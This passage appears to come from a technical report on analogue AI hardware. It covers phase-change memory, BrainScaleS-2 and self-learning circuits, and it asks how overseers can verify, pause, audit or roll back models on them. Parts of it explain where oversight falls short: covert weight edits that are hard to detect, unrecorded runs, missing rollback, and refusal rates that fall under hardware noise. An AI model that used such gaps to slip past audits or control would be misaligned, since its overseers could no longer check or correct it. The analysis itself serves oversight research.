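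*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) measures the effect of copying weights on a different analogue circuit. Accuracy with copied weights was 93.3 per cent when the transistors' thresholds varied by 1.3 millivolts. At 5 millivolts, the median across ten random mismatch patterns was 76.7 per cent and the lowest was 53 per cent. Retraining the four worst cases on their own circuits raised their accuracy to between 88 and 96 per cent. Smaller transistors vary more, so weights are harder to copy between denser analogue chips.

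A safety test on one chip is therefore only partial evidence about another. A manufacturer could retrain the network on every chip it sells, but each chip would then have different weights. Overseers could not use a checksum to confirm that two customers had the same model, and they would need to test each chip separately.

Individual neurons can also fail after training. Cramer and colleagues imitated this by silencing 15 per cent of the middle-layer neurons in a trained network, which raised the error by 37 per cent. The error rose by only 10 per cent when they had also silenced random neurons during training.

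### Connecting many chips

BrainScaleS-2 cannot reuse its spiking neurons for different parts of a network during a run, because their voltages never stop changing. A network too large for one chip therefore needs more chips, whereas a digital chip can run a large network in pieces by saving one piece's state while it computes the next.

Ilmberger and Schemmel designed a case for 24 chips, which hold about 12,000 neurons. Their prototype connected four chips, and they expect that at least 120 could work together, giving 61,000 neurons. A spike takes between 0.9 and 1.3 microseconds to reach another chip, roughly a tenth of a typical time constant at the chip's usual speed. Under heavy traffic the delay varies by about 15 per cent, which adds to the differences between runs.

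### What an observer can measure

Spikes and weights are digital, so an inspector can read them exactly. The neurons' voltages are analogue and must be converted to digital values, and the chip has two kinds of converter for this. The slower kind samples 256 neurons at once every 1.7 microseconds and records each voltage as one of 256 levels (8 bits). For a neuron with a time constant of 10 microseconds, that gives about six samples per time constant, enough to follow the general course of its voltage but not its fastest changes.

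The faster converter takes 29 million 10-bit samples a second. It suits close study of individual neurons, because recording 256 neurons at that rate would produce 74 billion bits a second, about 60 times as much as the slower converters deliver. It can also measure the voltage that represents a neuron's adaptation, the gradual slowing of its firing under a steady input. Cramer and colleagues used a software model to estimate the synaptic currents from the spikes and weights instead of measuring them, so even their full recordings left out part of the network's state.

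Measuring a capacitor's voltage can disturb it, because any charge that flows into the measuring circuit leaves the capacitor. Designers normally limit this with an amplifier that copies the voltage. The high accuracy of the trained networks is only weak evidence that any disturbance is small, because the converters were active during training and the weights would have adjusted to a constant disturbance along with the mismatch.

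Recordings also do not uniquely identify a neuron's settings. Kaiser and colleagues trained a neural network on 600,000 runs to infer seven settings of one neuron from its voltage. The network narrowed down some of the settings but left a wide range of plausible values for one that controls adaptation. An inspector can read the settings directly from the chip's digital memory, but the same settings produce different behaviour on another neuron. A description of the chip therefore needs both the settings and the measurements.

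### Control without a pause button

A host computer can easily copy the digital part of a network by saving its weights, connections and settings in a file. But loading that file, even onto the same chip, may not reproduce exactly the same neurons. On the first BrainScaleS system, *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) found that rewriting the analogue settings was the main source of variation between trials. BrainScaleS-2 stores its settings in a newer circuit, which Pehle and colleagues describe as more stable over time.

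An operator can freeze the weights by stopping the processors from changing them. Because the weights are digital, they do not drift as weights in phase-change memory can. The neurons may still change with temperature, so the chip may behave differently even when its weights are frozen.

Analogue circuits interfere most with pausing, because the capacitors keep leaking after the input stops. With a time constant of 10 microseconds, 37 per cent of a neuron's potential remains after 10 microseconds and less than 1 per cent after 50. A network with feedback may also keep firing without input. An engineer can reset every neuron to its resting state, but resuming a computation from the middle would require restoring the voltage on each capacitor and the synaptic currents, and nobody has recorded those values.

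An engineer who wants to study a decision therefore has to run it again from the start, and noise will make the new run slightly different. The noise also makes the effect of an edit harder to measure. Suppose changing a weight delays a spike by 0.5 microseconds, while noise moves the same spike by about 1 microsecond from run to run. The delay would be hard to detect from one run before the edit and one after. About 60 runs of each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. This is practical because the chip is fast. At 1.6 milliseconds a run, the length Kaiser and colleagues used, all 120 runs take about a fifth of a second, excluding data transfer. Engineers can measure an edit's average effect this way, but they cannot recover what happened in a particular run that nobody recorded.

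Cutting the power stops the chip at once but, as on Loihi 2, erases any unsaved learned weights. The main difficulty is reacting in time. At the speed of the digit test, the chip would process 17,000 images in the 0.2 seconds a person takes to press a button. A program on the chip's own processors could monitor the neurons and intervene much sooner, but those processors also handle learning and voltage readings, so monitoring would compete with both.

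## Phase-change memory chips: weights stored as electrical conductance

Phase-change memory chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny piece of material and implement the neurons in digital circuits, usually without spikes. BrainScaleS-2 does the reverse, with analogue neurons and digital weights. In a phase-change chip, the conductance never quite matches the value in the engineer's file and keeps changing after it is set, so the network on the chip differs from the one in the file.

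Each memory device contains an alloy that conducts well when its atoms form crystals and poorly when they are disordered, as in glass. A short, strong pulse of current melts part of the alloy, which then cools too quickly to crystallise. A weaker pulse lets the crystals grow back. Varying the pulses can set the conductance anywhere between the two extremes. The device keeps its state when the power is off, according to IBM Research.

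### How a grid of devices multiplies

The devices sit in a grid, one at each crossing of a row wire and a column wire. To multiply a matrix of weights by a list of inputs, the chip applies a voltage to each row in proportion to one input. The current through each device is the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents that flow into the same column add up:

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

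Here $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$, $G_{ij}$ is the conductance of the device where row $i$ crosses column $j$, and $I_j$ is the total current in column $j$.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Output A has weights of 2 and −1, and output B has weights of 0.5 and 1.5. With inputs of 2 and 1, output A should be 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and output B should be 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. The chip represents an input of 1 as 0.1 volts and a weight of 1 as 10 microsiemens. A conductance can't be negative, so each weight uses two devices on separate column wires, and the chip subtracts one wire's current from the other's.

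| Output | Positive wire (microamps) | Negative wire (microamps) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 4 | 0 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 3 |
| B | 5 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 | 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 2.5 |

All eight devices work simultaneously, and the weights stay in place. *Phase change memory based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* describes an IBM chip with several grids of 512 by 512 devices. Each grid can perform 262,144 multiplications at once.

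### The cost of converters

The rest of the network is digital, so the chip has to convert every input to an analogue signal and every column current back to a number. Precise converters need a lot of power and chip area. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, note that both grow exponentially with the precision of analogue circuits.

Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication. A grid with 512 inputs and 512 outputs performs 262,144 multiplications with only 512 output conversions. But a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 64 such grids, and each of its outputs is the sum of eight partial results. According to *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026), each grid converts its partial results separately before digital circuits add them up, so the matrix needs eight times as many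 conversions as it would on a single grid large enough to hold it.

Designers therefore tend to use coarse converters, which lose accuracy. A 6-bit converter distinguishes only 64 levels. If its range covers the largest currents, the steps between levels are too coarse for the small ones, but a narrower range cuts off the largest currents. Many chips make this worse by using one range for a whole grid, because a separate range for each column would need extra circuitry about as large as the converter itself.

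### Write error, read noise and drift

The devices add three kinds of error. Write error is the difference between a device's intended conductance and its actual conductance after programming. Some write error always remains, however often the chip measures and adjusts the device. Read noise is a fluctuation that makes two readings of the same device differ. Drift is a gradual fall in conductance as the glassy part of the alloy settles into a more stable arrangement.

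Write error is the largest of the three on IBM's 64-core test chip, from which Büchel and colleagues take their noise model. Their formula gives the standard deviation of the error for any weight, with both expressed as percentages of the largest weight. The standard deviation is about 8 per cent for a weight at 50 per cent of the maximum, and about 4 per cent for a weight at 10 per cent, which is nearly half the weight itself. The relative error is therefore greatest for small weights, which make up most of a trained network.

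Drift roughly follows a power law:

$$G(t) = G_0\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

$G_0$ is the conductance at time $t_0$ after writing, and the drift exponent $\nu$ sets how fast the device drifts. If $\nu$ is 0.05 and $t_0$ is one second, the conductance after a day (86,400 seconds) is $86{,}400^{-0.05}$ times $G_0$, or about 57 per cent of its starting value. Most of this loss comes early, because each tenfold increase in age removes 11 per cent of what is left.

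The exponent varies from device to device, which makes drift harder to correct. If every device had the same exponent, all the currents would shrink by the same factor, and a digital circuit could multiply them back up. The table shows how much conductance remains for three values of $\nu$.

| Time since writing | $\nu$ = 0.04 | $\nu$ = 0.05 | $\nu$ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 66% | 61% |
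| 1 day | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| 1 year | 50% | 42% | 35% |

In the two-by-two example, suppose the 20-microsiemens device has an exponent of 0.06, the 10-microsiemens device on the negative wire has 0.04, and the other devices have 0.05. After a day, output A has fallen from 3 to 1.39 and output B from 2.5 to 1.42. The chip divides both by 0.57, the fraction that remains at the average exponent. This restores B to 2.5 but brings A only to 2.45. A is now smaller than B, so a network that picks the larger output would give a different answer.

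In their simulations of phase-change memory, Karfakis and Gupta apply one such correction to each layer and treat the remaining differences between devices as a separate error to reduce. Correcting each device separately would remove more of the error, but the chip would have to measure every device and store its correction digitally, which would defeat the purpose of analogue storage.

### What IBM has built

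IBM's 64-core chip is made with a 14-nanometre process, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM analog AI chip uses phase-change memory*. A digital network links the cores, and digital circuits apply the activation functions. The chip has 8-bit inputs and outputs and can run in a high-precision or a low-precision mode. Each weight is stored in four devices, two for each sign. Using two devices per sign instead of one reduces the write error by a factor of about 1.4.

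Another IBM chip, which the company tested on speech recognition, has 35 million devices and can hold up to 17 million weights. Mezha.Media reports that in laboratory tests the chip achieved 14 times the performance per watt of similar systems.

These results come from real devices, but the networks were small. Büchel and colleagues write that experiments on chips of this kind have confirmed the benefit of noise-aware training only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights. A language model with 3.8 billion weights would need more than 220 of the speech chips.

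Denser memory could narrow the gap. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a project supported by IBM and the memory maker Micron, describes an analogue grid of stacked flash memory that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, 3.8 billion weights would take up about 790 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large GPU. Flash stores charge instead of changing the structure of an alloy, so its errors would differ from those of phase-change memory.

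### Training language models to tolerate noise

Büchel and colleagues adapted two language models to analogue hardware: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and the version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion. They call the adapted models "analogue foundation models".

The original model first generates 20 billion tokens of text. A copy then learns to reproduce the original's predictions on that text while the training program imitates the hardware. On each forward pass, the program rounds the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits and adds a random error to every weight, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 per cent of the largest weight in its channel (the weights that feed one output). The program applies its corrections to the weights without the added error. Because the errors change on every pass, the copy can't adapt to one pattern of errors and has to learn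 weights that work despite small changes.

After each update, the program also clips unusually large weights. In tests on Phi-3-mini, clipping raised the average score on noisy hardware by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by only another 0.5. Clipping helps because the largest weight sets the scale for all the others. The noise model gives a weight at 10 per cent of the maximum an error of 43 per cent of the weight's value, which falls to 26 per cent if clipping lowers the maximum until the same weight is at 25 per cent.

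The table gives average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. For "simulated write error", Büchel and colleagues added random errors from the noise model to the weights and averaged the scores over repeated runs, usually ten, each with different random values. LLM-QAT is a training method for digital chips with 4-bit weights.

| Version | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit digital | 70.0 | 45.5 |
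| Original, simulated write error | 62.0 | 35.7 |
| Noise-trained, simulated write error | 66.2 | 40.9 |
| Noise-trained, rounded to 4 bits on digital hardware | 66.6 | 41.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit digital | 65.7 | 40.2 |

Noise-aware training recovers about half of the lost performance, and the remaining drop is largest on difficult tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini's score fell from 79.9 in its original form to 71.4 after noise-aware training with simulated write error, and Llama's fell from 45.8 to 30.8.

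The fourth row shows that the same noise-trained models did slightly better when Büchel and colleagues rounded their weights to 4 bits for a digital chip, which can also reproduce those weights exactly every time. Any advantage of an analogue chip would therefore have to come from its speed and energy use.

Neither language model ran on an analogue chip in these tests. The main results also leave out drift and read noise. Büchel and colleagues tested these separately on two of the benchmarks, and the noise-trained model again held up better than the alternatives. Their energy estimate also comes from a simulator, and puts an analogue system at 3.6 times the efficiency of an idealised GPU that is never idle. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the efficiency of an actual GPU, Nvidia's A100, for models that fit on the analogue chip.

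### Rearranging a model instead of retraining it

Noise-aware training is expensive. Phi-3-mini needed about 230 hours on 96 GPUs. Karfakis and Gupta avoid it by changing how the chip represents the weights, without changing what the network is meant to compute. A simplified form of their method is

$$Wx = R^{\top}\,(RW)\,(x-\mu) + W\mu$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights, $x$ the input, $\mu$ the average input and $R$ a rotation, which mixes the outputs together in a reversible way. The chip stores $RW$ instead of $W$. A digital circuit reverses the rotation afterwards and adds $W\mu$, which engineers calculate in advance.

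The rotation spreads out large values. If two outputs are 10 and 0, a rotation can replace them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, so both become 7.07. The converter then only has to cover values up to 7.07, so its steps can be finer. Reversing the rotation restores 10 and 0. Rotation also spreads out large weights, which lowers the largest weight much as clipping does.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory, a different type of analogue device. The simulation used 6-bit converters and represented the device one day after the weights were written. Phi-4's average score fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent without their method, but only to 72.2 per cent with it. The method also worked in simulations of phase-change memory, although smaller language models recovered less fully than larger ones. If the same holds on real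 chips, the cost of retraining will no longer be a serious obstacle.

### A chip that computes with drift

A chip from Peking University uses drift, which is usually a fault, as part of a calculation. Cai, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe the chip in *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*. They built it to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain from medical scans. A memristor is a memory device whose conductance depends on its past.

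The program starts with a smooth surface and deforms it to match the scan. A small neural network calculates how fast and in which direction each point should move, and the program moves the points in a series of steps. Large steps save time but are less accurate. A conventional program takes a step, estimates the error and retries with a smaller step if the error is too large.

On the new chip, the conductance of a phase-change device represents the step size. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) explains that the conductance drifts at a rate the engineers measured beforehand, so the step size changes predictably. If the error exceeds the limit, the chip rewrites the device and lets it drift to a smaller step. Other phase-change devices, each holding one of 16 levels, store the neural network. The network is tiny compared with language models, and its largest weight matrices are 128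 by 128.

One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds at an error tolerance of one in ten million. Cai and colleagues report that the chip is 3.8 to 36 times faster than the best chips designed for the same kind of calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power. They also report that the whole reconstruction runs 50 to 478 times faster than on an A100, but that comparison combines hardware measurements with simulation.

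The larger figure seems to come from the least demanding setting. According to Maier, the chip took 426 milliseconds at the strictest tolerance and 3.8 milliseconds at the loosest, which was one in ten. The GPU took between 1.8 and 21 seconds, depending on the tolerance. The ratio of the longest times is about 50, and the ratio of the shortest is about 470. A surgeon who needed an accurate surface would therefore get the fiftyfold speed-up.

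Peking University's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), is misleading. The chip finishes one step of a geometric calculation in less than 10 milliseconds, a typical timescale for neurons, but it does not simulate them. BrainScaleS-2 does, and runs about a thousand times faster than the brain. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that the developers hope to use the chip for surgical navigation and early screening for Alzheimer's disease, but the speed figures cover only the surface calculation.

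### Reading the weights back

An auditor who wants to know what weights a phase-change chip holds has to measure the conductance of its devices, because a checksum of the weight file confirms only what the engineers intended to write.

The chip already has circuits for measuring each device, which it uses while writing the weights. An auditor with access to them could apply a voltage to one row at a time and record the current in each column. Averaging repeated readings would remove much of the read noise, though not its slowest fluctuations. The result would describe the chip at that moment, including write errors and drift.

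The auditor cannot recover the original file exactly from these readings. If the file uses 4-bit weights, with 15 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, then in Büchel and colleagues' noise model, write error alone would push almost 40% of the weights near half the maximum closer to a neighbouring value than to their own. If the engineers used Karfakis and Gupta's method, each device also holds a mixture of many weights, so the auditor has to undo the rotation before comparing the readings with the file.

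An auditor could still tell one model from another, because the errors average out over millions of weights. Detecting a subtle change is harder without a copy of the altered weights. Suppose the write error has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the maximum weight, and somebody shifts each of a million weights by 0.1 per cent of the maximum. An auditor with both versions of the file could check which one fits the readings better, and the difference would be about 20 standard deviations. With only the approved file, the auditor would have to notice that the average squared error was 0.04 per cent larger than expected, and no noise model is likely to be accurate enough for that.

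### How often to check

Drift slows with age, so an auditor can space the checks further and further apart. If a device's exponent differs from the average by 0.01, each tenfold increase in age adds about 2.3 per cent to the error that remains after an overall correction. An auditor who checked after one hour, ten hours, four days, six weeks and fourteen months would find about the same amount of new drift each time.

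Temperature also affects conductance, so a chip that has moved from a cool room to a hot one may need checking sooner. Rewriting the devices brings their conductances back towards the target values but introduces new write errors, so the auditor has to repeat any test that depended on the old errors.

### Do findings on the digital copy carry over?

The best evidence comes from a safety test in which Büchel and colleagues gave the models harmful and harmless requests. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82 per cent of the harmful requests. With simulated write error, it refused 73.3 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points across sets of random errors. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the errors seem to have made it more compliant in general.

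The spread in refusal rates may matter more than the average. Llama's average rate of refusing harmful requests hardly changed, but the standard deviation was 8.7 points. Each set of random errors represents writing the weights to a chip once, so two chips written from the same file could easily differ by 10 points in how often they refuse. A safety test on the digital file would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular chip behaves when running either model in its original form.

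Noise-aware training made the results more consistent. The noise-trained Phi-3-mini refused 81.5 per cent of harmful requests without write error and 80.7 per cent with it, and the standard deviation fell to 2.5 points. For models like this, the digital copy is a reasonable guide to the chip's average behaviour but a weaker guide to any single answer, because a small error can still change a close decision.

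Nobody appears to have tested whether more detailed findings carry over, such as which units in a language model cause a refusal. An auditor could repeat the analysis on many digital copies with different simulated errors and trust only the findings that appear in nearly all of them. More directly, the auditor could load the weights measured on one chip into a simulator and analyse that copy, which would include the chip's own write errors. The copy's accuracy would depend on how well the simulator reproduced the converters, and the copy would become less accurate as the devices drifted.

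Activations are easier to inspect than weights. Each layer's output passes through a converter, so an inspector can record exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, if the chip's designers make them accessible. Replaying a run is less reliable because read noise changes those numbers slightly each time.

Small edits are difficult because rewriting a device may introduce an error larger than the intended change. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave the original weights in place and train small additional matrices that adjust the model's output. Their method saves up small updates until they are large enough to write. An engineer could later remove the additional matrices and return to the original weights, which would be unchanged except for drift.

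An operator can stop the chip by cutting its power, but the weights keep drifting while it is off. The model also stays on the chip, so anyone who steals the chip or finds it after it is thrown away has an approximate copy of the model.

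## Circuits that learn through their own physics

The networks on phase-change chips get their weights from a digital computer. On BrainScaleS-2, analogue circuits run the network, but digital processors still calculate how each weight should change. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have built a circuit that learns without a processor. Each element adjusts itself according to the voltages across it, and together the elements learn the task. What the circuit learns is stored as voltages on capacitors, so no weight file exists unless somebody measures the circuit.

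### A circuit and its twin

*Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid of 32 adjustable resistors that meet at 16 nodes. Each resistor is a transistor, and the voltage on its control terminal, or gate, sets its conductance. A capacitor stores this gate voltage, which acts as a weight. An operator applies input voltages to some nodes and reads the output at another. The currents settle in about a microsecond.

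To learn, the circuit has to compare its own answer with the right one, so the researchers built the network twice. Both copies receive the same inputs. The free copy produces its own output, while a feedback circuit holds the output of the clamped copy closer to the right answer. Transistors in matching positions share a capacitor, so the two copies always have the same weights. A small analogue circuit at each position changes the shared gate voltage $G$:

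$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{V_F^2 - V_C^2}{V_0 R_0 C_0}$$

$V_F$ and $V_C$ are the voltages across the free and clamped transistors. The constants (0.33 volts, 100 ohms and 22 microfarads) set the speed of learning.

Suppose two of these resistors connect in series between a 0.4-volt input and ground, and the output is the voltage at the point where they meet. Their conductances are equal, so the output is 0.2 volts. The target is 0.3 volts, and the clamped copy is held halfway between the two, at 0.25 volts. The table shows one learning step of 100 microseconds.

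| Resistor | $V_F$ (volts) | $V_C$ (volts) | $V_F^2 - V_C^2$ | Change in gate voltage (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0175 | +2.4 |
| Output to ground | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.0225 | −3.1 |

The first resistor now conducts slightly better and the second slightly worse, and both changes raise the output. With initial gate voltages of 2.0 and 1.8 volts, the output rises from 0.2000 to 0.2006 volts. The circuit takes 10,000 such steps per second of learning.

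Neither resistor receives the target or any information about the other resistor. The rule works because a network of ordinary resistors settles at the voltages that waste the least power, so holding the output at any other voltage wastes more. The rule changes each conductance to reduce this extra power, which reaches zero when the free copy gives the right answer. For transistors the argument is only approximate, because their conductance also depends on the voltages at their ends.

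### Tasks, speed and power

That dependence lets the circuit learn tasks that no network of ordinary resistors can. One is XOR, in which the output should change only if exactly one of two inputs is on. The circuit learned XOR in about five seconds and learned to fit a curve through eight points in about four. In 29 tasks of this kind, it generally corrected the average output first, then the slope and finally the curvature, though some error remained.

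While solving XOR, the transistors in one copy used a total of 151 microwatts, or about 10 picojoules per transistor for each answer. Dillavou and colleagues compare this with roughly 15 picojoules per weight on an efficient supercomputer and 1 picojoule on a specialised Qualcomm chip. The prototype is therefore no more efficient than good digital hardware, and its figure excludes the equipment that supplies the inputs. The team expects a miniaturised version to be 100 times faster and use 100 times less energy, but nobody has built one.

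Learning takes far more power, about 100 milliwatts per element or 3.2 watts in total, but an operator can switch the learning circuits off after training.

### Why the weights keep moving

*Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the remaining error to the circuits that carry out the learning rule. Even when the free and clamped voltages agree, each circuit produces a small current that shifts the gate voltage by roughly 2 volts per second. In the worked example, the learning signal at the first resistor starts at 24 volts per second but falls to 2 when the output is about 13 millivolts from the target, at which point the unwanted current can cancel it.

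This bias also moves weights that the task does not determine. Many combinations of the 32 gate voltages give the same output, and the circuit drifts among them until some voltages reach their limits. When the researchers alternated between two tasks and spent long enough on each, the circuit got worse at one while training on the other, whereas a more precise circuit would have learned both.

Their remedy, overclamping, keeps the nudge large even when the error is small, and shortens the learning step instead. With it, the circuit correctly classified all the points in a simple test, even when the inputs were so close together that the standard method often failed. Without such a remedy, an inspector cannot take steady performance as evidence that the weights have stopped changing.

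### Equilibrium propagation

The general theory behind such circuits is equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). It applies to systems that settle into a state $s$ minimising a quantity $E$, called the energy. For a network of ordinary resistors, $E$ is the power.

In the free phase, the system receives an input and settles at $s_0$. In the nudged phase, the trainer adds a weak pull towards the right answer, so the system now minimises $E + \beta C$, where $C$ is the error and $\beta$ the strength of the pull. It settles at a slightly different state, $s_\beta$. For any weight $\theta$,

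$$\frac{dC}{d\theta} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta}(s_\beta) - \frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta}(s_0)\right]$$

The left side is the gradient that backpropagation would calculate. The right side requires only a difference measured at the weight, because nudging the output shifts the state of the whole network, which carries information about the error to every element.

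The Pennsylvania circuit uses a close relative called coupled learning, from *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020). Coupled learning sets the output voltage directly instead of pulling on it. It lacks equilibrium propagation's mathematical guarantee but has worked well in practice.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. The first is that the system settles in both phases. If it is still moving when the trainer measures it, the difference between the phases includes motion unrelated to the error. The weights also have to change much more slowly than the state, as *Physical learning beyond the quasistatic limit* (2021) explains. The Pennsylvania circuit meets this condition easily, since its voltages settle in about a microsecond and its weights change over about 18 milliseconds.

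Influence between units must also be symmetric, as it is between the two ends of a resistor. If unit A drives unit B but B has no effect on A, nudging B leaves A unchanged, so the weights that feed A do not change, however much they contributed to the error. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) tries to extend the method to systems without this symmetry.

Finally, the nudge must be small. For a single unit with energy $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \theta s$ and error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target, the true gradient is $\theta - y$, but the formula gives $(\theta - y)/(1+\beta)$. This estimate is 9 per cent too small when $\beta$ is 0.1 and half the true value when $\beta$ is 1. Comparing a nudge towards the target with an equal nudge away from it brings the estimate within about 1 per cent of the true gradient when $\beta$ is 0.1.

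Real circuits can't make the nudge as small as it should be in theory. If the unit is at 0.2 volts and the target is 0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.01 moves it by only a millivolt, which is about how much the two Pennsylvania copies already differ. The 2023 experiments therefore moved the output halfway or all the way to the target.

### The largest results so far

*Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of much larger versions of the Pennsylvania design. According to the paper, the largest nonlinear circuit of this kind built so far has 32 elements. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a 10-layer network trained on GPUs to recognise photographs.

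| Work | Hardware or simulation | Adjustable elements | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillavou and colleagues, 2023 | Hardware | 32 | XOR and simple curves | Learned in seconds |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulation | 147 | Classifying radar signals | 97.2% correct |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulation | 1,247 | Recognising handwritten digits | 98.1% correct |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulation | 13,664 | Writing sentences with a vocabulary of 122 tokens | 94.8% to 100% grammatical |
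| Kerjan and colleagues | Simulation | Not stated | Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | Right category in top five guesses 86.8% of the time |

The ImageNet result is close to the 87.8 per cent that backpropagation reached on the same network. This suggests the learning method can scale, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could run this type of network efficiently.

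Pandey and colleagues model real transistors, so their results apply more directly to hardware. But their digit and language networks have no units between inputs and outputs. Conventional linear classifiers already reach about 96 per cent on the digits. The language network also uses an existing language model, SciBERT, to turn each token into numbers. These simulations show that many elements can learn together, but they don't show that a deep circuit of transistors can learn.

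### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop backpropagation, argued in 2022 that hardware like this might give up one of the main advantages of digital computers, which is that any suitable machine can run a network's weight file. Because of mismatch, a network that learns on one analogue device may come to depend on that device's quirks, and its weights would then be wrong for any other device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton as calling such a computation "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware".

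Some of the knowledge can be saved if a new device learns to reproduce the old one's answers to many examples while the old one still works. This process is called distillation.

Several studies support the claim that learned weights fit the device they were learned on. In simulations, *Adaptive Learning Rule for Hardware-based Deep Neural Networks Using Electronic Synapse Devices* (2017) found that networks using weights calculated for identical devices lost accuracy as the devices became more varied, while networks that learned on the devices themselves did not. *Hardware-aware in situ Boltzmann machine learning using stochastic magnetic tunnel junctions* (2021) describes a circuit that learned to compensate for differences between its magnetic components. In an ideal model, the same weights produced output substantially different from what the circuit had learned to produce.

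*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) concludes that engineers cannot simply train an analogue network once and copy its weights to other hardware. Measurements on the Pennsylvania circuit suggest that this is too strong as a general rule. The circuit's free and clamped copies share gate voltages but use different transistors, so comparing them is a small test of copying. In 2025, Dillavou and colleagues did this with neither output clamped and found that the node voltages differed by about 1 millivolt, while a typical voltage across an element was about 100 millivolts.

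The 32 learned settings therefore gave nearly the same behaviour on a second set of transistors. This circuit's worst imperfections are in its learning circuitry, which affects the settings it reaches but not how it behaves once those settings are frozen. The settings would probably also work in a separately built circuit, though no one seems to have published that experiment.

Pandey and colleagues provide further evidence that copying can work. They trained the digit network on ideal simulated transistors, then applied its settings to transistors with random mismatch. Accuracy hardly fell, even when the mismatch was more than ten times what they expected in a commercial part. This only partly tests Hinton's argument, because a network trained on ideal transistors cannot have learned to rely on one device's quirks. A network trained on an imperfect device might be harder to copy.

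The degree of mortality thus depends on how much the devices vary and how closely the learning has adapted to them. Hinton's argument may be right for large, dense circuits that learn by themselves, but nobody has built one to test it on.

### Getting the knowledge out

The most direct way to preserve what a circuit has learned is to measure its elements. The Pennsylvania circuit has wiring that reads every gate voltage while learning is off. But the measurements have a resolution of about 40 millivolts, and a single learning step in the worked example changed the gate voltages by only 2 or 3 millivolts. Dillavou and colleagues often saw the output improve through changes too small for their instruments to detect. A more precise converter could solve this problem.

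Large circuits may not have such wiring. Dillavou and colleagues note that a larger version of their design would not need a separate connection to each element, which they consider an advantage. Without those connections, an inspector would have to infer the weights from measurements at a few accessible nodes.

Nguyen and Vu (2026), in *Blind directions of physical learning networks*, calculated how much such measurements can miss. They used a network of ordinary resistors laid out like the Pennsylvania circuit, with eight accessible nodes. Eight nodes form 28 pairs, so steady measurements at those nodes give at most 28 independent numbers, too few to determine the network's 32 conductances. In one calculation, one resistor's conductance rose to 15.2 times its starting value while the other resistors compensated, and nothing changed at the accessible nodes.

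This ambiguity prevents an inspector from learning how the circuit produces its answers. Someone could still copy the circuit's behaviour, because any set of conductances that gives the same measurements also gives the same answers at those nodes.

When raw settings do not transfer to a new device, calibrating it can help, and engineers do this with BrainScaleS-2. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) shows that raw settings make faulty optical chips compute the wrong function, and proposes a way to train a network once for use on many such chips. Its results are numerical, not hardware measurements.

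Distillation needs no access to the elements, but it copies only the behaviour that the examples show. XOR has only four possible inputs, so four examples are enough, but distilling the language models for phase-change hardware took 20 billion tokens of text. Even then, a copy may behave differently on an unusual input. It may also compute the same answers in a different way, so an inspector would have to repeat on the copy any analysis of the original's elements.

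### Control without copies

Without a reliable copy, an operator can't roll back a system that has learned something harmful. In the Pennsylvania circuit, one switch freezes all the elements, but the operator can't directly set an individual gate voltage. To return to an earlier state, the operator has to train the circuit again, and it may end up with different weights because of the drift. Retraining takes seconds for a circuit with 32 elements, but losing the earlier state of a system that had learned for months could be serious.

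Freezing is also temporary in the present design, because the capacitors do not hold their voltages well. Dillavou and colleagues expect that future versions will need digital memory at each element. If engineers could read and write that memory, they could save and restore the weights, so rollback may depend partly on whether the circuit is designed to allow this.

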